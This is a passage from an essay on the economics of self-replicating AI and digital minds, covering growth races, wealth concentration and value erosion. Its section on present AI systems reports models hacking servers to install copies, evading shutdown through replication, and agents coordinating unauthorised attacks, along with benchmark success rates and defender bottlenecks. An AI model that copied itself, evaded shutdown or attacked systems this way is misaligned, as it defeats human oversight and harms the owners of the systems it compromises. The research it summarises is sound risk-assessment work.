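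Unclaimed resources, such as an asteroid that nobody has reached, have no owner to pay and no guard to evade, so only a replicator's own speed and other parties' claims can limit its growth there. Those claims can come late and still matter, because a population that doubles every month gains half its final size in the last month. If a replicator would otherwise grow for 30 months, others can halve its final size by claiming everything that remains at month 29. If they do so at month 20, it reaches only about a thousandth of that size.

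A self-limiting population can leave resources unused without losing them to an unrestrained replicator if it guards them. Similarly, a nature reserve can stay wild for as long as somebody keeps loggers out. If guarding idle hardware takes 1 per cent of what the hardware could produce, the owners can leave nearly all of that capacity unused and the replicator gets nothing. Guarding resources is easier on Earth than on the frontier in Hanson's model of space colonisation, where nobody can enforce a claim.

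### Restraint that ends when someone breaks it

The 30-month calculation also assumes that a billion minds do nothing while one agent overtakes them. They could adopt conditional restraint, limiting themselves only as long as everyone else does. After 20 months the replicator and its copies number about 0.1 per cent as many as the others, who would have ten months to respond if they noticed then.

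If the self-limiting population responds by copying itself as fast as the unrestrained replicator, the replicator equation implies that the replicator's share of the total will stay where it was when that response began.

| Month in which the others start doubling | Replicator's copies by then | Its share from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.05 million | 0.1% |
| 23 | 8.4 million | 0.8% |
| 25 | 34 million | 3.2% |
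| 28 | 268 million | 21% |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 52% |

If the others can grow only at a fraction f of the replicator's rate, the time it needs to catch up is multiplied by 1/(1 − f). If they start growing at month 20 and double every two months, the replicator would need 20 months from then to catch up, instead of ten. If they grow at 90 per cent of its rate, it would need about 100 months.

Matching the replicator's growth preserves the distribution of power but ruins the abundance. Doubling every month for ten months would turn a billion minds into a trillion. If total resources stayed the same, each mind would have a thousandth of what it had before, which cancels Drexler's thousandfold gain. Removing the replicator or cutting off its supply of machines is much better.

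Defenders have to act before month 30, because they must remove copies faster than the replicator adds them. If they can remove 10 million a month, they lose control soon after month 23, and a tenfold increase in capacity gives them only a little over three more months. Late detection can lose them about as much time. A replicator that hides until it has 1 per cent of the others' numbers leaves defenders between six and seven doublings before it matches those numbers, compared with ten if they detect it at 0.1 per cent. The doubling time matters even more, since ten doublings take ten months in the example but only a month if each takes three days.

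A credible threat to respond might deter unrestrained copying without anyone having to carry it out. An agent that expects to be stopped at 0.1 per cent, and then to lose even that, has little reason to start copying. But deterrence doesn't work on software that copies itself blindly, or on a person who releases it and profits before anyone reacts. Joint enforcement is also difficult, because everyone benefits when somebody removes a replicator but each party would rather leave the job to others.

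### Can the others copy the replicator's strategy?

Conditional restraint works only if the restrained side can do roughly what the replicator does. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano examined a general version of this idea. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, humans with similar resources could use an analogous one to gain about as much influence. An unaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The humans' influence should also be flexible, so that people can decide later how to use it.

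The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy, so both would win, which is impossible. The second player therefore has no such strategy.

In the example, the assumption implies that minds with 99.9 per cent of the resources at month 20 can end up with about 99.9 per cent of the influence. They would only have to be able to use their slack to compete as effectively as the replicator when they needed to, without living as it does.

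Christiano thought this assumption could fail, and much of his interest was in how it could. It fails if people cannot build AI systems that are as capable as the unaligned ones and also do what people want, because owners of unreliable machines can't safely respond to a fast replicator by ordering their machines to expand. It also fails to the extent that people don't care about the long run, since those who spend everything now are not competing for later influence. In the comments on the post, he argued that this gives unaligned systems a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics.

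Suppose nine-tenths of the population in the billion-mind example will not take part in any response. At month 20, the replicator's numbers are then about 1 per cent of the remaining tenth's, instead of 0.1 per cent of the whole population's. If the remaining tenth then matches the replicator's growth, the ratio stays at 1 per cent, so the loss happens only once. But if a population keeps diverting a tenth of its growth to comfort, its lead shrinks every month, and the replicator catches up after about 100 months. The one-time description fits a population with fixed living costs, because those costs shrink relative to a growing economy.

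Christiano was particularly worried that people would hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. This is worse than opting out because it adds to the opponent's resources as well as reducing the number of defenders. If owners rent machines to a replicator because it pays well, a vigilant population could end up helping the replicator displace it.

Wei Dai, a commenter, objected that humans may be unable to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it, and that AI systems that defer to their users' mistakes will lose to systems that don't. Christiano replied that users need not choose the strategy. They could ask their AI to gain resources and keep its users in control, and let it judge which resources will be useful. This reply seems right if the AI is trustworthy, but it leaves most of the difficulty in making the AI trustworthy.

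Defenders have no good counterpart to some of a replicator's strategies. A replicator can hide, while a data centre has to stay at an address its customers know. The replicator can also steal machines from people who would not steal. Humans need food, air and an intact planet, so they have more to lose in a destructive conflict than software with many backups. The strategy-stealing assumption looks strongest for ordinary growth and investment, where both sides can do the same things, and weakest for theft and sabotage. There, the rest of the population must defend better than the replicator attacks, which depends on technology as well as on their share of resources.

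### How well present AI systems copy themselves

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, set out its "rogue replication" threat model in 2024. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) says METR treated autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Besides copying themselves, such agents would have to keep obtaining machines and keep the copies running while people tried to stop them, so the threat model covers the whole growth condition, including the loss of copies.

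RepliBench, a benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute, breaks the problem into parts. Its 20 evaluations include simplified versions of tasks such as buying computing power from a cloud provider. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of them, which cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60 per cent. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines.

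An average of 60 per cent on separate tasks is a poor guide to the chance of completing them all in sequence. If each of four stages had an independent 60 per cent chance of success, only 13 per cent of attempts would complete all four. The UK AI Security Institute concluded that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would also have to avoid detection.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) had reached a much more alarming conclusion in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They reported that systems built on two openly available models, from Meta and Alibaba, could already replicate themselves, and could use replication to avoid shutdown and create chains of copies. They warned of "an uncontrolled population of AIs". In a follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the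 same group argued that earlier evaluations had missed this ability because they tested subtasks, whereas the group tested the whole process. According to Air and colleagues, a fairly small model in the follow-up succeeded 70 per cent of the time.

The disagreement is largely about where replication begins and ends. Air and colleagues point out that the model in the follow-up already had access to the machine it copied itself to. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) say in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that the group did not demonstrate the full replication loop. They add that neither that work nor RepliBench shows sustained replication against realistic obstacles, such as having to acquire resources and evade detection.

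Uuk and colleagues rate Pan's work as weak evidence that AI systems can replicate autonomously and RepliBench as weak evidence that they can't, so their overall verdict is "speculative". The label describes the quality of the evidence, and they caution against reading it as a low probability. Their verdict covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

Later experiments address part of the criticism. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research gave each model a deliberately vulnerable server on an isolated network and told it to break in, install a working copy of a model and start it. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The middle column of the table excludes refusals, and the last column counts them as failures.

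| Model doing the work | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model rather than copies of themselves. The Qwen models copied their own weights, and their copies could attack further servers. In one run, the smallest Qwen model spread across four machines on three continents in 2 hours 41 minutes without human help. In a separate series, a larger Qwen model succeeded in 19 per cent of attempts on the first server, 9 per cent on the second and 6 per cent on the third. The servers had different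 weaknesses, so the decline may be due more to the targets than to any deterioration in the copies.

A 6 per cent success rate could be enough to sustain a population. Each replication took between 30 and 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intrusion. A copy that made one attempt an hour for ten days would make 240 attempts and, at 6 per cent, leave about 14 successors. By the growth equation, any success rate above about 0.4 per cent would be enough.

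Like the 30-month example, that calculation assumes that suitable machines are always available. A lineage that doubled every hour would need more than 20 million H100s after about a day. Few servers on the internet have suitable chips, and Air and colleagues think that finding ones an agent can reach and break into is probably the main bottleneck. They gave their agents the target's name, and their servers lacked the defences that real ones have. Failed attempts would also alert defenders, who might then find the copy in much less than ten days. So the experiments show that the copying step works, but they barely measure the loss rate or the supply of machines.

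A replicator's large numbers may make up for the unreliability of individual copies. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an AI-driven worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, released into an isolated virtual network. Individual agents often failed to break into a machine, but other active copies could keep trying until one succeeded, and the worm had no single point of failure. This differs from the collaboration in Crawley and Tanaka's model because copies can gain from repeated attempts without learning anything from one another.

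Cheaper hardware could ease the shortage of targets. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report experiments at Anthropic on household devices such as television boxes. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will reach that level by the end of 2026. Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to be slow, with a doubling time of days, but hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off.

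Critics replied that the experiments were too simple and did not demonstrate self-replication, partly because the controlling model ran on other hardware, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* adds that the researchers had removed some security steps. These are good reasons to doubt the forecast for the end of 2026, but weaker reasons to expect the remaining steps to stay difficult for long, because success rates rose quickly in Palisade's tests.

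A population of replicators on household devices could also be enormous yet control little computing power. If each device had one ten-thousandth of an H100's computing power, a billion of them would equal 100,000 H100s, or 0.5 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Such a population could do a lot of damage, for instance by attacking other systems, but it would not use up the abundance.

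A replicator that can copy itself still needs something to start it copying. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations of models released up to October 2025. Results differ when a task gives an agent a reason to copy itself. Air and colleagues cite a study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test with a similar purpose. An automated process keeps shutting down part of the service that an agent is supposed to maintain, and the researchers watch whether the agent deploys copies of itself.

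Crawley and Tanaka also count recruiting agents that are already running as population growth, even though no agent is copied. They give the 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face as an example. OpenAI's agents used a message board to share discoveries and coordinate unauthorised attacks on outside systems. The agents were pursuing rewards in an evaluation rather than trying to increase their numbers, so a replicator does not need a drive to reproduce.

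People could also release an unrestrained replicator deliberately. Air and colleagues expect criminals and state-aligned groups to have reasons to do so, and every model that copied its own weights in their tests is publicly available. Some developers have made replication less prominent in their safety policies. Anthropic initially listed it among the capabilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, then reduced it to a checkpoint, and removed it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up releases. Such policies could only cover the developers' own models. If someone built a replicator on open weights, the owners of the machines it ran on would have to detect and remove it.

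## Whether secure property preserves abundance

If the owners of machines can prevent theft, anyone who wants another copy has to pay for it. A lineage that spends its money on copies then has more members and less money for each, but it takes nothing from its neighbours. The neighbours' share of total wealth can still shrink, because parties that reinvest more of their income than others hold a growing share even when everyone obeys the law.

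### Why wealth moves to those who save most

Frank Ramsey conjectured in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) that society would eventually divide into patient households, who own all the capital, and impatient ones, who own none.

Economists measure impatience by the rate ρ at which a household discounts the future. If a household values consumption by its logarithm and lives entirely on its investments, its best plan is to spend a fraction ρ of its wealth every year. With a return of r, its wealth then grows at r − ρ. For two households that earn the same return,

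W₁(t)/W₂(t) = [W₁(0)/W₂(0)] × e^((ρ₂−ρ₁)t)

This is the formula for two competing replicators, with money in place of population size. The return cancels out, so a boom that enriches both households does not slow the shift of wealth from one to the other.

The return does determine whether the less patient household gets richer or poorer in the meantime. If the interest rate stays constant, Hayashi explains, some households' wealth grows without limit while others' shrinks to nothing or to subsistence. But when capital has diminishing returns, patient households push the return down by saving, until it equals their rate of time preference, ρ. Households with a higher ρ then consume more than their income. Ramsey conjectured that the most patient household would end up owning all the capital, and Becker (1980) proved a version of this. Mitra and Sorger (2013) later showed that in Ramsey's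 original continuous-time setting this happens after a finite time, even if nobody can borrow. The other households in these models still earn wages, but these would be little help if they had fallen to the cost of hardware.

Mistaken beliefs can reduce an investor's share of wealth as much as impatience does. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) studied economies with complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible future event. They found that only patience and beliefs determine who survives, meaning whose share of consumption does not shrink to zero. Suppose investors with logarithmic values can bet every year on the toss of a fair coin. Someone who puts the chance of heads at 60 per cent will bet too much on heads and fall behind an investor who knows the coin is fair by about 2 per cent a year on average. Adding two percentage points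 to ρ would have the same effect. In later work, Blume and Easley showed that their earlier conditions are necessary but not sufficient for survival.

These results can fail when markets are incomplete. Other preferences then affect who survives, and the market may stop favouring accurate beliefs. One reason is that people cannot gamble away assets they cannot sell or borrow against. A household that cannot borrow against its future income, for example, can lose its savings but will still have the income. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, argue that restrictions such as borrowing limits can be desirable when people disagree about the odds. Humans who had to trade with much better forecasters might therefore want some of their property to be impossible to sell.

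### A shrinking share of a growing total

Suppose humans own 99 per cent of all wealth, and each year earn 10 per cent on it after costs and consume 3 per cent of it. AI systems own the remaining 1 per cent, earn the same return and reinvest everything. With continuous compounding, human wealth grows at 7 per cent a year and AI wealth at 10 per cent. The human share falls to 50 per cent after ln 99 / 0.03, or about 153 years, by which time human wealth has grown about 45,000-fold.

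| Year | Human share of wealth | Growth in human holdings | Growth per person if numbers rise 1% a year | Growth per person if numbers rise 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 96% | 33-fold | 20-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 100 | 83% | 1,100-fold | 400-fold | 7.4-fold |
| 153 | 50% | 45,000-fold | 9,800-fold | 21-fold |
| 200 | 20% | 1.2 million-fold | 160,000-fold | 55-fold |
| 300 | 1.2% | 1.3 billion-fold | 66 million-fold | 400-fold |

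These humans save 70 per cent of their income and still end up with a tiny share. But their consumption grows as fast as their holdings, so they live far above subsistence. If they also misjudged the odds as badly as the bettor above, their share would fall to half in about 91 years.

The last two columns show the effect of dividing holdings among more heirs. Copying could divide them much faster. If a digital person's lineage doubled every year while its holdings doubled only once in ten years, it would end the decade with 1,024 members, each with about a five-hundredth of the original fortune. Secure property confines this loss to lineages that copy themselves. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, model a harsher case, in which new people keep arriving with no wealth and existing people don't provide for them. Depending on conditions,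 either the most patient own all the capital or some of the less patient keep part of it. Newcomers in that model can save from their wages, but a copy paid only its running cost could not.

### Fixed resources

The growth in the table is in things that industry can make more of, unlike land. Thomas Piketty writes, in a passage from *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* quoted in Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of Capital* (2018), that the economist David Ricardo's chief concern in 1817 was the long-run course of land prices and rents. If the price of land rises in proportion to total wealth, the amount of land that humans can afford depends only on their share of that wealth. By year 300, their holdings would buy 1.3 billion times as many machines as at the start, but only about an eightieth as much land.

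Rising land prices are a danger mainly to people who have to buy or rent. Someone who already owns a farm can keep it, however high the price goes. Humans, unlike software, need food and living space, so they would be wise to hold a good part of their wealth in land.

Land may matter little for a long time. Owners of natural resources receive only about 5 per cent of the world's income, and this share shows few signs of rising, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025). But Trammell and Patel expect the share to approach 100 per cent if industry eventually reaches the limits of technology and fills the world with solar panels and robot factories.

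If energy use grew in step with wealth, the economy in the example would use the Sun's whole output in about 350 years. Humans would own only 0.26 per cent of it by then, but that share would be around 50 billion times humanity's present energy use. They could live on the income from it indefinitely. But patient buyers might bid up asset prices until yields fell to, say, 1 per cent. If humans still consumed 3 per cent of their wealth each year, their holdings would shrink by 2 per cent a year and return to their starting level in about 1,230 years.

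### The dispute over capital after full automation

An essay by Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, set off a wide debate. Piketty had claimed that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when capital needed workers to use it. As capital accumulated, they argue, extra tools were of little use without extra workers, so returns fell and wages rose, which kept inequality in check. They expect this check to disappear once robots can do the work.

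The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. For the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If nearly all income came from capital, the income coefficient could reach about 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest income coefficient recorded for any country is 0.63.

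After that, they expect wealth to concentrate further among those who started rich, save most and can bind their heirs to do the same. Among people who save equally, they expect it to go to those who roughly follow the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth and corresponds to the 60–40 split in Lo and Zhao's model of lineages. Attitudes to risk did not matter in Blume and Easley's complete markets because investors could make up for cautious or reckless portfolios by saving more. The essay rejects the view that wealth will end up with people who have high birth rates, since large families leave each child a smaller inheritance. It adds that a permanent cap on inequality would reverse this conclusion, because large families would no longer be at this disadvantage.

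In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) objects that capital can grow without limit only if its return stays above depreciation plus impatience, however much capital accumulates. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value every year and savers want 3 per cent for waiting, capital has to earn 33 per cent. A shortage of land could eventually pull the return below that, and so could faster progress, which makes old machines obsolete sooner. Patel said in a 2026 podcast that an H100 chip costs more to rent than it did three years earlier, which is some evidence against rapid obsolescence so far. But the higher rent probably reflects the present shortage of chips, so it is weak evidence about the long run.

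Albrecht is right that labour's share need not fall to zero, but his argument is less reassuring about who ends up owning the capital. If accumulation stops because returns have fallen to what the most patient savers require, the economy is in the steady state that Ramsey described, where less patient households have already spent their wealth. People who live on investments do better under the runaway growth that Albrecht doubts, because high returns let them consume 3 per cent of their wealth each year and still get richer.

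It is also unclear whether anyone would keep reinvesting everything. Ramsey noted that a person might reach the greatest possible rate of enjoyment and have no use for more income. In the podcast, the economist Alex Imas argued that people mostly accumulate money for comfort and status, and that great industrialists of the past went on to build libraries. Trammell answered that some rich people seem to keep wanting more capital, but that their heirs or foundations usually spent the fortune. Patel thought a few such people would be enough if they lived much longer or found a way to make a trust keep accumulating. In the example, 1 per cent of wealth was enough. Patel also thought that selection among AI-run firms would favour those that grow.

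Several critics ask why the share should matter. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson wonders whether people need to own robots if robots already meet all their material desires. The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, says he would be delighted to have a thousand times what he has now while other people owned galaxies. Their case is strong if the only concern is subsistence, but it depends on small shareholders keeping what they own.

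### Living on investments

Hanson thought that people with a reasonable mix of assets could live on them, and under his growth model they might not need much. If investments return 45 per cent a year, the rate at which his model economy grows, a person who needs $30,000 a year can live on the returns from about $67,000. Someone who starts with $100,000 has $1.4 million after ten years, but someone who starts with $50,000 runs out of money in the fourth year.

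Many people are below any such threshold. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42 per cent owned no shares in 2022. The poorer half of the population holds about half its wealth in real estate, mostly homes, which are not used to make chips or robots. Small investors may also be unable to invest in the fastest-growing firms, because private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 to 19 per cent since 2000.

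Trammell was more hopeful in the podcast with Patel. He pointed out that over 80 per cent of the value of sizeable American companies is still open to public investors, and that high returns and falling prices would let people buy a lot with small savings. This may well be true for people in rich countries who buy shares in time, but it is harder to believe for poor countries, which own little of the AI industry and could lose the advantage of cheap labour that has helped them catch up.

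Those who do own enough could slow the loss of their share by putting their wealth in trusts that limit spending. If the humans in the example consumed 0.3 per cent of their wealth a year instead of 3 per cent, their share would take about 1,530 years to fall to half. They would consume a tenth as much at first, but after 85 years they would be consuming more than they would have at the 3 per cent rate.

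### Who would enforce the property rights

The most serious objection to living on investments is that the owners may not be able to keep them. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* points out that a property right is often just a row in a database, which has force only because a state is willing and able to enforce it. Assuming that property is safe therefore means assuming a good deal about who governs. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns that society will have less incentive to care about humans once it no longer needs their labour, and that existing powers will become harder to dislodge.

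Trammell and Patel accept that workers would lose the bargaining power they get from being needed for production. They suggest that ordinary people might keep some power through their ability to cause destruction, and that a society could deliberately preserve enough of that ability to give everyone a say. Zvi finds this unconvincing, because humans' share of the useful capacity for violence would also fall towards zero. AI systems could have most of that capacity well before they owned half the wealth, for instance if humans employed them to run the police and the army.

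AI systems might respect human property if they owned property themselves and wanted the law to protect it. Zvi mentions a proposal to give them property rights partly for this reason. He replies that throughout history, groups in power have seized the wealth of rich but powerless minorities while continuing to respect one another's property. AI systems could do the same to humans.

The rivals' temptation to seize human property would depend on how much humans still owned. Seizing all of it would double the rivals' wealth in year 153 of the example, but would add only 25 per cent in year 200 and 1.2 per cent in year 300. If a seizure cost the rivals 5 per cent of their own wealth in fighting and lost trust, it would stop being worthwhile after about 250 years. That cost would probably also fall as the rivals grew stronger, so humans could not count on becoming too poor to be worth robbing.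 They would be in most danger while they still owned a large share of the world's wealth but could no longer defend it.

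## What competition would remove, and what it would cost to keep

Even when property is secure, wealth moves towards whoever spends least on anything except growth. Several writers go much further and argue that competition eventually removes everything that does not help its owner expand, such as leisure, art, care for the weak and perhaps consciousness. This is value erosion, the loss of things people care about because parties that give them up compete better. It can happen without poverty, since a lineage of digital minds could become rich enough to own a galaxy while losing everything that would make that wealth worthwhile.

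The blogger Scott Alexander gave the best-known version of the argument in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Alexander argues that if a competition rewards X, and one competitor finds a way to get more X by sacrificing something everyone values, its rivals must make the same sacrifice or lose. Once they all have, they are as evenly matched as before but have permanently lost what they gave up. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi counts fourteen such scenarios in Alexander's essay. In one, fishermen would all gain from using filters but cannot punish anyone who refuses. In another, a Malthusian scenario, a population of rats grows until only those that do nothing but compete and consume survive.

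Bostrom made the argument about evolution in a 2004 essay, *The Future of Human Evolution*. In a passage that *Utopia in the Fog* quotes, he describes developments that keep producing complex and intelligent organisation but gradually eliminate "all forms of being that we care about". In his later book *Superintelligence*, he imagines a very wealthy, technologically advanced society with nobody in it to benefit.

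How much a competitor has to sacrifice depends on what it needs to win. *Moloch*, a reply to Alexander's essay, gives the example of a political campaign, which might win on appearance alone or might also need a minimum of substance, in which case some substance survives. If clients choose digital lawyers only by price, firms will drop everything that adds to the price, but if clients also insist on honesty, firms have to keep the kinds of honesty that clients can check. Competition is more likely to remove qualities that nobody can check. The reply repeats Alexander's example of coffee growers who use a pesticide that raises yields but makes customers ill, which is profitable only while the customers don't know. Consciousness may be the extreme case, since a client has no obvious way to tell whether a digital lawyer is conscious.

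### Which costs compound

Suppose two parties start with equal wealth, and each would grow by 10 per cent a year if it reinvested all its income. One does so. The other spends 1 per cent of its income on things it cares about, so it grows by 9.9 per cent. After 1,000 years, the ratio of the first party's wealth to the second's is

e^((0.100 − 0.099) × 1,000) = e¹ = 2.7

The party with other interests still has 27 per cent of the total, which is a long way from elimination.

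More generally, if a party diverts a fraction *s* of its income while its rival's wealth grows by a factor *G*, the ratio of the rival's wealth to its own grows by a factor of G^s. For a given *s*, the party's relative loss therefore depends on how much growth remains, not how fast it happens. If wealth grows in step with energy use, it can double 44 more times before industry uses the Sun's whole output, and 82 more times before industry uses the output of every star in the Milky Way.

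| Share of income diverted | Shift in the ratio after 44 doublings | After 82 doublings | After 1,000 years at 10% (144 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 5% | 4.6 | 17 | 148 |
| 10% | 21 | 290 | 22,000 |
| 50% | 4.2 million | 2.2 trillion | 5 × 10²¹ |

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander seems to assume people are 100 per cent selfish, and that niceness can triumph if they are only 95 per cent selfish. If that means spending 5 per cent of income on others, a nice party that starts level with a selfish one has 18 per cent of the total after 44 doublings and 0.7 per cent after 1,000 years. The nice party survives, but "triumph" overstates the result. If every party is 95 per cent selfish, however, none loses ground.

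A one-off cost does not compound. A party that gives away half its wealth will have half as much as an otherwise equal rival after one year and after 1,000. Similarly, a party that starts growing a year late stays a year behind. If growth is 10 per cent a year, it has about a tenth less wealth than it would have had. But if the economy doubles every year, a party that pauses for ten years to reflect ends up with 1/1,024 of the wealth it would have had. Even a one-off delay can therefore be ruinous when growth is fast.

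A fixed cost does little harm to a party whose wealth is growing. Suppose a party's wealth grows by 10 per cent a year and it spends 1 per cent of its starting wealth every year. In the long run, this reduces its wealth as much as giving up 10 per cent at the start. If it instead spends 1 per cent of its current wealth every year, its growth falls to 9 per cent, and a rival that started equally rich and spends nothing is 22,000 times as rich after 1,000 years. Keeping a fixed number of humans in comfort is therefore cheap for a growing civilisation. Even a civilisation that could use all of the Sun's output would give up only about one part in two billion of it by leaving the sunlight that reaches the Earth untouched.

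| What a party might want to keep | How the cost behaves |
|---|---|
| Time to reflect before expanding | One-off, but large if rivals double every year |
| Comfort for a fixed number of humans | Fixed, so it shrinks relative to wealth |
| An untouched Earth | Fixed, though large while most industry is on Earth |
| Happy lives created after expansion ends | Close to nothing until then |
| Leisure and art for a growing population | Compounds |
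| Refusing to cheat, or to use workers who suffer | Compounds wherever cheating or suffering pays |

In a talk recorded in Schaeffer's notes, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, then a senior research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, distinguished two types of alignment tax, the competitive disadvantage of having AI systems pursue good values. The first comes from developing and deploying such systems, which might be slower or more expensive. The second comes from the values themselves, such as a moral rule against cheating, and would remain even if the first disappeared. The first type can be one-off, as when a trustworthy model takes six months longer to build, or recurring, as when it needs 5 per cent more computing power for every task.

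Costs that fall on workers are harder to bear under free entry, because there is no profit to absorb them. In the earlier example, 15,625 copies each earn $2 an hour and cost $2 an hour to run. If a conscious copy needed 1 per cent more hardware than an equally productive unconscious one, it would lose two cents an hour. Covering that loss for the whole workforce would take about $310 an hour, or 2 per cent of the $15,625 that goes to the owners of fixed inputs. If consciousness needed 10 per cent more hardware, the subsidy would take 20 per cent. In either case, competition would remove consciousness from the workforce unless the owners cared enough to pay.

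### Expanding first and spending later

A party can avoid most recurring costs by waiting. If it wants a universe full of happy people, it can reinvest everything while growth lasts and create the people afterwards. Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption rests partly on this idea. Carlsmith illustrates it with a utilitarian, who wants to maximise happiness, competing with a machine whose goal is to maximise paperclips. They behave identically until the end, when one makes happiness and the other makes paperclips. Selection then favours patience, as it does among Ramsey's households, but not paperclips over happiness.

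For example, a self-replicating space probe could carry such a plan with almost no loss of speed. It already has to carry engines, fuel, tools for building more probes and an enormous store of technical knowledge. An instruction to create happy lives once there is nowhere left to go, or to obey orders that arrive later, adds almost nothing to that load. Suppose it slows the probe by one part in a trillion. After 10 billion light-years, the probe would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, or about four days late if it travels near the speed of light. One part in a trillion is a guess, but even a much larger delay would be small compared with the effects of dust, collisions and the uneven spacing of stars.

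The reply depends on expansion ending, as it eventually must in our universe because the territory within reach runs out. As the unclaimed territory shrinks, the reward for burning resources to expand faster shrinks too, and a party that wants happy lives can stop burning them while plenty are left. If unclaimed resources were endless, even a tiny handicap would eventually matter, and a patient party could always do better by waiting longer, so it might never spend anything.

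It also has to keep to its plan while it waits. If there is a 1 per cent chance of abandoning the plan during each doubling, the chance that it lasts is 64 per cent over 44 doublings and 24 per cent over 144. Exact copying can prevent accidental changes, but the planners may still change their minds. Carlsmith worries that agents come to value things for their own sake that they once wanted only as means, as a miser does with money. Competition would favour such an agent, since it would no longer be tempted to stop growing and spend.

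Waiting also doesn't help with values about how the expansion happens. Carlsmith points out that the most competitive strategy might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. A party that objects to these things cannot undo them by creating happy people billions of years later, though it might think the exchange worthwhile.

### Rivals who want growth for its own sake

In a longer version of the talk, *Can goodness compete?* (2025), Carlsmith argues that good values could be outcompeted even if people learned to make AI systems do exactly what they want. He expects human workers to become uncompetitive at almost everything, but that would not by itself make human values uncompetitive. Machines could do the work in service of human values, just as a security guard can protect someone else's children.

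Carlsmith thinks *Meditations on Moloch* doesn't adequately distinguish two problems. In an arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so both have a reason to negotiate. The race to burn the cosmic commons is similar if everyone in it would rather go slower. He is fairly hopeful about such cases, because everyone gains from an agreement and better technology may make promises easier to enforce.

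Carlsmith is more worried about parties with "locust-like" values, which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A paperclip maximiser would agree not to burn galaxies because it needs the metal, but a locust wants to burn them and so has no reason to agree. He imagines locusts burning a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner, which nobody who wanted to use the galaxy would do.

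A 1 per cent advantage in speed would be decisive. Suppose two civilisations start 10 light-years apart, and each keeps whatever it reaches first. Each has a 10 light-year lead in the direction facing away from the other. If one is 1 per cent slower, it loses that lead after 1,000 light-years, and its rival encloses it in a region about a hundredth as wide as the Milky Way. To keep the lead for the full 16 billion light-years that anyone can reach, it must be slower by less than about 6 parts in 10 billion. If the two start a million light-years apart, it can be slower by up to about 6 parts in 100,000 and still keep its lead.

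Burning more fuel probably wouldn't keep the locusts even 1 per cent faster than their rivals for long. Accelerating a probe to 99.9 per cent of the speed of light takes about three and a half times as much energy as reaching 99 per cent. Going from there to 99.99 per cent more than triples the energy for a tenth of the gain in speed. Patient rivals would also burn the fuel for the first few of these increases, because getting there first is worth far more to them than the fuel. The locusts' remaining advantage might be tiny, but it could still be more than a few parts in 10 billion.

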